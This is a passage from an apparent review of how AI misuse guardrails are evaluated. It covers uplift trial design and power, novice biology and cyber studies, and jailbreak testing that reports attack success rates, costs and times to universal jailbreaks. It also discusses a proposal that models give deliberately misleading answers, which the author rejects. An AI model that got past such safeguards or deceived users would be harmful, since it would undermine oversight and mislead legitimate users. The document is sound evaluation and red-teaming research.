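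Testing the guardrail and the course in the same trial does not make the guardrail's average effect harder to measure. If researchers split 740 people into four groups of 185, one for each combination of guardrail and course, 370 people still use the guarded model and 370 use the unguarded one. The interaction, which is the difference in the guardrail's effect between trained and untrained people, is much harder to measure. Researchers have to estimate the guardrail's effect in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. The result has four times the variance of the average effect estimate, so measuring an interaction takes about four times the total sample needed for an average effect of the same size. Kelly and colleagues give the same rule of thumb.

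Detecting an interaction of 7 points would therefore take nearly 3,000 people, plus those in the group without AI. Detecting the 3-point interaction in the invented table would take about 4,800 people in each of the four groups, or about 19,000 in total. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

Trials this large seem unlikely for dangerous topics, so researchers need to learn more from each participant, as Active Site did by scoring intermediate steps. Researchers could also compare groups with a larger difference in training, such as complete beginners and people who have used models every day for a year. But experienced users also differ from beginners in other ways, so this comparison would lose part of the benefit of randomisation.

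### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

In the invented example, the guarded model doubles the success rate, from 5% without AI to 10%. A trial with 103 people per group would detect that difference only about 28% of the time, and a smaller trial would detect it even less often. When a trial misses the difference, researchers could report "no significant difference" between people with the guarded model and people without AI, and a careless reader would conclude that the guardrail had removed all the uplift.

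Anthropic reported a three-arm trial in 2025 that had this weakness. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The unguarded group scored significantly higher than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists the trial's result only as "not significant", omitting the unguarded group's higher scores.

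With eight people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). Researchers would miss a difference of one standard deviation, which is usually considered large, more than half the time. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the guarded model helped less than the unguarded one, but weak evidence that it gave no help at all.

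Because of technical problems, the guarded group had three days and the others had two. The extra day, if it had any effect, probably raised the guarded group's scores, so it does not explain why that group did worse than the unguarded group. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak substantially reduced the model's usefulness, but cautioned that this might not apply to other jailbreaks. A crossed design would have included a group using the guarded model without the jailbreak. This trial had no such group, so it could not measure how much the jailbreak helped.

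Equivalence testing is a better way to show that little or no uplift remains. Researchers choose the largest difference they consider acceptable, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. To pass both, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the chosen bounds. A small trial tends to fail because its confidence interval is wide, so researchers can't get a reassuring result just by recruiting too few people.

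Only the upper bound on residual uplift matters, because it is not a safety problem if people with the guarded model do worse than people without AI. Suppose researchers decide that the guarded model may raise the success rate by at most 3 percentage points from the 5% achieved without AI. If the guardrail removes all the uplift, they need about 650 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below 3 points. With a limit of 1 point, they would need nine times as many people.

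Someone still has to justify the bound, which should be much tighter for a biological weapon than for a minor fraud. The result also applies only to the task in the trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule it out on others.

### Which mistakes matter most

The five groups in the crossed design allow ten comparisons between pairs of groups. If none of the differences were real and the comparisons were independent, ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here. But the correction would also lower the chance that a trial with 370 people per group detects the guardrail's 7-point effect, from 80% to 50%.

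Vaccaro and colleagues argue for lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. They want researchers to report results with and without the correction, along with each effect's size and confidence interval. Kelly and colleagues instead recommend a strict threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, even for a single test. They worry that early false findings will set bad precedents in a field where researchers still have many choices about how to analyse their data.

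The table shows what these recommendations would cost for the comparison between 17% and 10%.

| Risk of a false alarm | People per group at 80% power | People per group at 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 370 | 613 |
| 0.5% | 628 | 935 |

The argument for leniency is convincing when researchers are looking for danger, because missing real uplift is worse than adding unnecessary restrictions.

A test of whether the guardrail works has the opposite risks. A false alarm means concluding that a useless guardrail reduces success, and people may then rely on it. The same applies to a course meant to protect people from fraud. A lenient threshold therefore makes sense for finding residual uplift, and a strict one for claiming that a guardrail or protective course works. A trial with 935 people per group can have both high power and a low risk of false alarms, but few researchers can afford one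 that large.

### A three-arm trial in a school

The clearest large example of this design comes from education. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of an AI tutor on nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. It studied lost learning rather than misuse, and the guardrails were instructions meant to make pupils think for themselves.

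An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial, which took place in about fifty classes at a school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group of classes used only books and notes. A second group also had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in a simple chat window. The third had GPT-4 instructed to give hints but never the full solution.

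| Group | Practice score, out of 1 | Exam score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 0.137 higher (48%) | 0.054 lower (17%) |
| Guarded tutor | 0.361 higher (127%) | 0.004 lower (1%) |

Bastani and colleagues compared pupils using plain GPT-4, pupils using a guarded tutor and pupils with no AI. Plain GPT-4 harmed learning, and pupils with the guarded tutor largely avoided the harm. Without the guarded tutor group, the trial would have shown that AI can harm learning, but not how to prevent it. A comparison of only the guarded tutor with no AI would have found almost no harm, but readers couldn't have told whether the guardrails had prevented it or GPT-4 was harmless in the first place. Calculated in the same way as the share of uplift removed, the share of harm the tutor removed was about 93% (0.050 of 0.054), although both numbers are uncertain.

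The guardrail may not be what protected the pupils, because the tutor also gave more accurate help. Its instructions contained the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, while plain GPT-4 gave the right answer only 51% of the time when asked for it. However, Bastani and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's logical errors during practice led to worse results on the matching exam questions, and pupils with plain GPT-4 most often just asked for the answer. These findings suggest that copying caused most of the harm, so the rule against giving answers probably mattered more than accuracy. A fourth group, using a tutor with the correct solutions but no such rule, would have tested this directly.

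The exam results also show why equivalence testing is useful. The guarded tutor's effect was −0.004 with a standard error of 0.013, so the 90% confidence interval is about −0.025 to +0.017. The data are therefore consistent with a loss of up to 8% of the average exam score without AI. The tutor would pass an equivalence test with a bound of 10% of that average but fail with a bound of 5%. The researchers did not set a bound in advance, so this only illustrates the method.

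Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to each group, which reduces the information in the sample because pupils in a class share a teacher and influence each other. They allowed for this in their error estimates. A trial of a training course would have the same problem if people took the course in groups. If differences between classes accounted for 5% of the variation in scores, a trial with 20 people per class would need almost twice as many people as one that assigned them individually.

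Pupils' own impressions were unreliable here too. Those with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

The tutor's instructions improved pupils' results over plain GPT-4, both in practice and on the exam. The goal of a guardrail against misuse is harder to achieve, because the model must become less useful for dangerous work while staying useful for everyone else. A full trial should therefore also give the guarded and unguarded models to people with legitimate tasks.

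### When an unguarded model is too risky

The trial needs an unguarded group, which means giving volunteers a tool that the developer may consider too dangerous to release. The crossed design also teaches some of them to use it well. A harmless proxy task limits the danger, but volunteers could still remember what they learned or use the model for something else.

Kelly and colleagues recommend getting approval from an ethics board and informed consent from participants, who should be told that researchers will record their conversations. They also suggest offering the AI to the control group afterwards, so that everyone benefits. That offer is reasonable for a mathematics tutor but not for an unguarded model. It would be sensible for a misuse trial to also use supervised computers, run background checks and end access after the last session.

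Publishing the results is also risky, because a detailed account of how people succeeded could help others do the same. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposes more than one level of access to the results, along with advisory boards that include national security advisers for studies of bioterrorism. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to keep a secure register where independent reviewers can check a trial's plan before the trial begins. Both arrangements would let outsiders examine the methods without making the dangerous details public.

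These precautions may be enough for a model that is no more capable than the open-weight models people can download, because the trial would give volunteers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Even with them, an ethics board might reasonably refuse to approve a trial of a developer's most capable model.

Without an unguarded group, researchers can still compare the guarded model with no AI and use an equivalence test to see whether the remaining uplift is acceptably small. That may be the most important result for deciding whether to release the model. But it would not show whether the guardrail caused the low uplift, so it would not help a developer decide whether to keep the guardrail.

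Researchers might also reuse an earlier trial's results for the model without guardrails. This is risky because different participants, graders and time limits can change the result. Anthropic got quite different uplift ratios when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice.

A company can also test a guardrail through a staged release. If it introduces a new classifier to some accounts before others, for reasons unrelated to who the users are, it can compare the two groups without giving anyone a less guarded model than they already had. One of the researchers in Paskov and colleagues' study thinks companies and academics make too little use of this opportunity. The company would see what people asked for and received, but usually not what they did with it. Vetted access doesn't create comparable groups, because approved researchers differ from the general public in many ways.

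Testing only the models, without human participants, is cheaper. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) sent biology questions to commercial models through several added filters and recorded whether the model or the filter stopped each request. The main measure was selectivity, the percentage of risky requests stopped minus the percentage of similar harmless ones stopped. Total selectivity is the model's own selectivity plus whatever the filter adds.

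Two of the six combinations of model and filter met a standard that Mahato had set in advance, but their selectivity came from the model. Both used the same Claude Opus model, whose own refusals provided 55.3 points of selectivity. One filter added nothing, and the other reduced selectivity by 4.3 points. When Mahato tested the same two combinations on 104 new pairs of questions, they still stopped more risky requests than harmless ones, but they stopped too many harmless ones to meet a 20% limit.

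The same problem could arise in a human trial. If researchers add a classifier to a model that already refuses most dangerous requests, and compare the two together only with no AI, they may credit the classifier with the model's own refusals. Mahato's method would help them check for this before recruiting anyone. It cannot replace the trial, because the "uplift" in the paper's title is a change in test results, not in what people can do. None of the automated graders could reliably judge how much risky information remained in an answer, and Mahato does not claim to have shown any reduction in biological risk.

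Researchers could also run the full crossed design with an artificial guardrail on a harmless subject. For example, they could make a model refuse to help repair a certain kind of clock, then test whether trained volunteers complete the repair more often than untrained ones. No one would need access to a dangerous model, and the researchers could publish everything. But volunteers would have less reason to persist than a real attacker, and the artificial guardrail would probably be simpler than the ones companies use to block help with weapons. So the trial could show whether training helps people get past refusals, but not how much it would weaken a real safeguard.

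## Do guardrails hold back novices in practice?

Most people use AI models with the guardrails on, so studies of novices using ordinary commercial models come close to what a beginner would experience. Few of these studies include a second group using models without guardrails, so most can measure only the uplift that remains with guardrails on.

### Large gains on biology tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports some of the largest gains. The researchers gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of tasks to do on a computer.

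Ten of the participants, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design tasks. Each usually did just one, either with AI or without it. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours. People working with AI could switch between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while people working without it had ordinary web search.

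Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, an uplift ratio of about 3.4. Their headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5%, that interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of roughly 12% to 27%, and even the low end would be a substantial gain.

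The effect varied a lot between tasks. The table shows average scores out of 1 for four of them.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Practical questions about human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| The coding task with the largest gain | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

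Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, which makes the result less alarming. The time difference doesn't affect the comparison between novices with and without AI, because both groups had the same limits.

Six of the eight task sets in Zhang and colleagues' study relied on the same ten people, so much of the result depends on how those ten used AI. Its test scores also don't measure laboratory skill. The novices in Active Site's laboratory trial gained much less, using models from the same period without safety classifiers. Still, Zhang and colleagues' study is good evidence that models with guardrails in 2025 left a large uplift on difficult biology questions.

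### What the 89.6% figure means

Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous uses of AI in biology. They base this mainly on one figure, 89.6%. In the abstract, they write that this share of participants "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information (information with both legitimate and harmful uses). In the body of the paper, they write that the same share gave "no indication of difficulty" overcoming safeguards, which is accurate but a much weaker claim.

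After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. A language model read these notes and flagged 10.4% of them as describing a struggle with refusals or safety filters. The other 89.6% include notes from people who never met a refusal, who easily got around one, or who struggled but wrote about something else.

The instructions for the notes included no question about safeguards. Participants with AI were invited to describe times when the model was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, so someone who had spent an hour trying to get past refusals would probably have mentioned it, but someone who had encountered only two or three might not have.

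The coding also has problems. Zhang and colleagues say the percentages are based on 57 participants, but all the percentages for people with AI fit a total of 77 (10.4% is 8 out of 77). They may have counted the same person once for each task set. The language model also applied the label "LLM refusal" to 24.7% of the AI condition and 22.1% of the condition without AI. People without AI can't have had a model refuse their requests, so either the label meant something else or the language model often applied it wrongly. The label for difficulty with safeguards was applied only to people with AI, so readers can't check it against the condition without AI.

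Many of the questions were also ones that guardrails should allow. Several task sets covered general molecular biology, reading scientific figures or interpreting published research. Blocking a novice's question about standard laboratory techniques would have been a false positive. To judge the safeguards, Zhang and colleagues would need to separate the requests a developer wants to block from those it wants to answer.

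The long virology design task probably contained more of the first kind. When the researchers ran four models on it without human help, two refused most or all of the prompts. However, a participant who met a refusal could switch to another model, which is displacement within a single study. This is realistic, since a real attacker can do the same, but it means the results mostly reflect the most permissive useful model available and provide little evidence of how well any one company's guardrails work.

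That design task was also the only task set on which people with AI did no better than people without it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave all the human participants the key research paper, which left less for the AI to add. Refusals could also have contributed.

Some participants already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues describe the group as ranging from science students to expert red teamers. People who test AI models for a living may find refusals too routine to mention, and may get past them faster than a typical novice would.

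The lack of a group with unguarded models matters most for Zhang and colleagues' claim that safeguards hardly mitigate misuse, because the study is consistent with either a small or a large effect. If people with unguarded models would have scored 18% on these tasks, the guardrails removed only 1 of 13 points of uplift, or 8%, and the claim is right. If they would have scored 40%, the guardrails removed 23 of 35 points, or about two-thirds.

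Zhang and colleagues' platform logged nearly every query that participants sent. Counting the refusals in those logs and checking what participants did next would have been much more informative than looking for complaints in their notes.

### Refusals during cyberattack exercises

More direct evidence about refusals comes from the trial of cyberattack exercises that RAND ran for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete attack on a practice system. Half of them could use AI, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The challenges covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

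Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical experience. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an 18-point gain, which would matter if it were real. If the true completion rates were 20% without AI and 38% with it, the trial would have had only about a 70% chance of finding a significant difference, even with all 157 participants being novices. Dividing the participants by skill level lowered that chance, so the result doesn't show that guardrails held novices back.

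Half of the people with AI had at least one query refused. Of those, 40%, or roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. RAND concludes that the refusals made participants less efficient, but it does not list lower completion as an effect in its key findings.

A trial with a time limit can blur the difference between refusals that only slow people down and refusals that stop them from finishing. Participants had eight hours, so losing 40 minutes to refusals would take 8% of their time, which could be enough to stop them from finishing. The same delay would matter little to a criminal with a free month. But the trial could also understate the effect of refusals, because paid volunteers have a reason to continue, while a novice who is only mildly curious about hacking might give up after the third refusal.

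Comparing completion rates between people who were refused and people who weren't would not show whether guardrails hold novices back. Participants who got further into an attack probably asked more questions that looked like attacks, and so were refused more often. Refusals could therefore correlate with success even if they held everyone back.

RAND found that half of AI users met refusals, while the figure in the Scale AI study was 10.4%. Both results could be true if refusals are common but usually minor, because the studies measured different things. Someone who met one refusal, reworded the question and carried on would count towards RAND's half, but might never mention the refusal in a note about the task. The studies also covered different fields, one cybersecurity and the other biology.

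RAND's results were also soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

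These models were publicly available, so any guardrails they had did not stop them from completing the exercises. That does not necessarily mean the guardrails failed, because security students practice on similar challenges and a developer may want its model to help with them. The same agent might refuse to attack a company's real server. But novices' failure to complete the harder chains now reflects the limits of 2025 chatbots more than what novices can do. If an agent carries out the whole attack, developers can't rely on the user getting stuck at a later step that the guardrails don't block.

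### Two early studies that seem to disagree

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether AI helped people plan biological attacks. In RAND's study, participants who used models with guardrails did slightly worse than those without AI. In OpenAI's study, some participants used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, and they did somewhat better than those without AI. These results are not enough to conclude that guardrails explain the difference.

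*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND study. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan for one of four scenarios. RAND randomly gave each team either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Experts then scored how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale.

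Plans from teams with AI scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without it scored 3.52. No plan was a sound basis for an attack. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI.

Judging by the chat logs, guardrails seem to have hindered users. One model refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The other discussed an attack more readily, but its users still spent time getting around its guardrails and checking its answers. However, users of the first model also said it offered little beyond the published literature. If so, removing its guardrails would have saved them some frustration without improving their plans much.

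Differences between the teams probably mattered more than AI access. RAND added three teams with AI access outside the main comparison. Two had little experience with either biology or language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third was skilled at jailbreaks and got the highest score. But Mouton and colleagues found that its jailbreaking skill had not influenced its performance, and that its biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research. The team also finished late, and its plan did not go through the formal discussion among graders that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it below the best team in the main comparison.

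OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is more useful for thinking about guardrails, because it included both guarded and unguarded models. The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Each person worked alone on five written tasks for up to five hours.

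The experts with AI used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students with AI used the standard version, with its guardrails on.

| | Experts, research version | Students, standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness, out of 10 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Conversations with a refusal, by text search | about 1% | about 10% |

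The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. But only experts used the unguarded model and only students used the guarded one, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from guardrails and how much from expertise. OpenAI noticed that the experts asked more detailed questions, which could have got them better answers from either version. Testing both versions with both groups would have separated the two effects.

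Refusals slowed the students, who spent a "non-trivial" amount of time trying to get around the safety mechanisms, according to OpenAI. They might have gained more with the research version, but the study can't show how much more.

Even a crossed design would have been flawed, because the research version differed in more than its guardrails. It gave longer lists (18 items compared with 10 in one example) and cited sources and gave numbers more readily. Longer lists can raise a completeness score even if they contain nothing that a guardrail would have blocked.

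Counting refusals was also difficult. OpenAI's text search found refusals in 30 conversations with students, who used the guarded model, and 3 with experts, who used the unguarded one. When OpenAI instead used GPT-4 to look for refusals and errors, it flagged 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. Some of the flagged responses were connection problems. The gap between the two groups was therefore either tenfold or less than twofold, depending on the method.

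None of the gains OpenAI measured was statistically significant after it corrected for the number of comparisons, although the experts' gain in overall accuracy would have been significant without the correction. RAND's confidence interval comes within about a tenth of a point of OpenAI's result for experts, though the studies used different scales. So the two studies may not disagree.

OpenAI lists several possible causes of the difference, if it is real, besides the research model: its study had more participants, used a different scoring system, tested individuals instead of teams, and lasted hours instead of weeks. The experts' extra skill could also have affected the result.

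A 2024 Anthropic trial was better designed for this purpose. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists it as a three-arm trial with 30 experts, using both the standard version of Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful. The trial found no significant uplift, but with about ten people per arm, it could have detected only a very large effect.

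### Would misleading answers work better than refusals?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that, instead of refusing, a model could give a would-be attacker plausible but wrong information. A refusal is easy to recognise, so a determined user will look for the answer elsewhere. A wrong answer could make the user more confident in an approach that won't work.

The paper reports that refusals are less effective than misleading answers. But the study did not test this, because no participant was assigned a model that deliberately misled them.

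Some of their results make the idea plausible. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average. People who are so often wrong without realising it might well follow bad advice.

Other results count against it. Based on a language model's coding of their notes, 83.1% of participants showed signs of having tried to check AI answers, and 51.9% showed signs of being unsure which of several models to believe. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and did outside research to settle it. A misleading answer from one company's model would often stand out in the same way, unless every other model gave the same wrong answer.

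RAND's 2024 study allows a rough comparison between refusals and unreliable answers. Teams whose model often refused scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet, while teams whose model answered more freely but less reliably scored 0.56 points lower than the internet-only teams. Mouton and colleagues suggest that some of the lower-scoring teams may have accepted inaccurate information without checking it. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument, but with four teams per model, neither difference was close to statistically significant, and the models differed in many other ways.

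Misleading answers would probably work better in some fields than in others. In a biology laboratory, a bad instruction might waste weeks before anyone noticed. In a cyberattack, the user can often run the code and see within seconds that it doesn't work. An AI agent can run this check itself.

The larger problem is that guardrails also block legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond to people who defend computer systems. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, models refused outright in 12.2% of the conversations. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% for malware analysis.

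Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a defender whose request contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit". They refused no requests for log analysis, which uses little of this language. Defenders and attackers need many of the same words, so a guardrail that reacts to those words will block requests from both.

A defender who is refused at least knows to look for help elsewhere. If the models had given misleading answers instead of refusing, about one in eight of these conversations would have contained deliberately false advice, including nearly half of those about system hardening. A technician could leave a server open to attack while believing it was secure. In a laboratory, the same policy could ruin a vaccine researcher's experiment or injure someone.

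Developers would also find it harder to correct their mistakes. People complain when a model refuses a reasonable request, and those complaints help developers discover that their classifier is too strict. People can't complain if they don't know that a model has misled them. If they later learned that it sometimes gives false answers on purpose, they would have reason to distrust its correct answers about biology and security too.

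Misleading answers therefore look like a poor general replacement for refusals, even if they slow attackers down more. A company with strong evidence of harmful intent, such as a long record of suspicious requests from one account, might be justified in using them, but it could simply close the account instead. To make a case for misleading answers, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a model that refuses, one that misleads or one without guardrails, then give the same models to honest users and count the errors they fail to notice.

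## Do guardrails hold against people determined to get past them?

Volunteers in an uplift trial try to finish a task, and the guardrail is only one obstacle. In adversarial safeguard testing, a form of red-teaming, skilled testers or their software attack only the guardrail and record how often or how quickly they get past it. These tests have no proxy task or comparison group, so they can measure how hard a guardrail is to break, but not how much uplift it removes.

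Deliberate attacks also reveal weaknesses that ordinary refusal rates miss. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI put 360 dangerous requests to four leading models, ten times each, without jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only one of the 360. Judged by refusals, the two models were equally safe, but when FAR.AI attacked them, it found nearly 250 reliable jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

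### Three measures of a break

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get forbidden help from the model. If testers make 1,000 attempts and 30 succeed, the rate is 3%. An attempt can be a single message or a whole conversation, so rates from different tests may not be comparable.

Other testers measure the time or money they need to find a jailbreak that works reliably. This measure is closer to the problem a real attacker faces, but the result depends heavily on the testers' skill and tools.

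Testers can also count universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. The count rises as testers try more attacks, and ten slight variations on one idea can look like ten separate weaknesses.

### How a low success rate adds up

The company Gray Swan runs public jailbreaking contests and uses the attacks it collects to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last two columns apply this formula to the biological results.

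| Model and date of results | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 10 attempts | Biological, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% | over 99% |

As with refusals, attempts to get past a guardrail are not independent. If they were, almost everyone who tried a hundred times would get past a guardrail that stops 97% of attempts. But if a model always answers the same 3% of requests and never answers the rest, someone who needs an answer to one particular request would have only a 3% chance of getting it, even after a hundred attempts.

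Success also depends on who is trying. In contest figures Gray Swan reports for 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had the same independent chance of success, a person who sent only 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break, yet only 1,179 people (26%) ever got one. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, so the 2.8% is an average over many people who never succeeded and some who succeeded many times.

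Persistence can help an attacker more than the formula implies, because people learn from failed attempts. It can also help less, because a company may ban an account that keeps triggering its filters.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI tested the four models in the week of 13 July 2026, using the same attacks and requests for each. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI made 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and one experienced tester made another 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tried each attack on eight requests per domain, retested the promising ones on 24 more, and ran those that still looked promising on the full set of 72. Even so, the test took several hundred thousand prompts.

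An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%). It worked on a request if automated graders judged the reply compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
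| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for chance or grading errors to explain. Expertise also mattered a lot. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random search, which suggests that cheap automated testing can find a model's weak areas even though it understates how weak they are.

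The dollar figures are less certain than the ranking of the models. They cover model queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and those in the table are simple averages of spending per jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding a first jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable, correcting for near-duplicates. By that estimate, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where it broke, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581, so Gemini no longer breaks for under $300. The models rank the same on both measures, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain on the simple average, at $24, and its most expensive on the other estimate, at $206.

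FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also overstates one result. It describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". But $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the random or expert attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. Grok 4.3, an earlier version, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, all from the expert's attacks. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3.

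Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. This fits the results without jailbreaks, where each model's outer filters blocked at least 80% of biological requests before they reached the model. In cyber, the filters for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also blocked most requests, while those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 blocked none.

However, when people on FAR.AI's team checked a sample of replies, they found that the automated graders had missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. If those misses were random, an attack that worked on all 72 biological requests would score about 48, short of the 54 it needed to pass. The misses were probably not random, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass. Still, some attacks that met FAR.AI's own definition of a biological jailbreak may have gone uncounted.

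The same check supports the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The team read 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the models on the leaderboard, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review.

### How long the British government's testers need

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute attack a system until they find a universal jailbreak, and record how long it takes. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's biological safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

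The Institute had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Progress was also uneven. Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's red team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

In spring 2026 the Institute's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports about the same time. Davies gave a figure of ten minutes for content outside biology, so OpenAI had probably extended its stronger protections to cyber, although the systems and requests were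 different. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the test, but the Institute could not verify the final version. The Institute has since tested GPT-5.6, so six hours may not be its latest result.

These improvements do not come automatically with more capable models. In data from a public attack contest, the Institute found that models' general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. FAR.AI reached a similar view, noting that the two models that held up came from companies that had spent more than a year improving layered safeguards.

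### Why rankings can disagree

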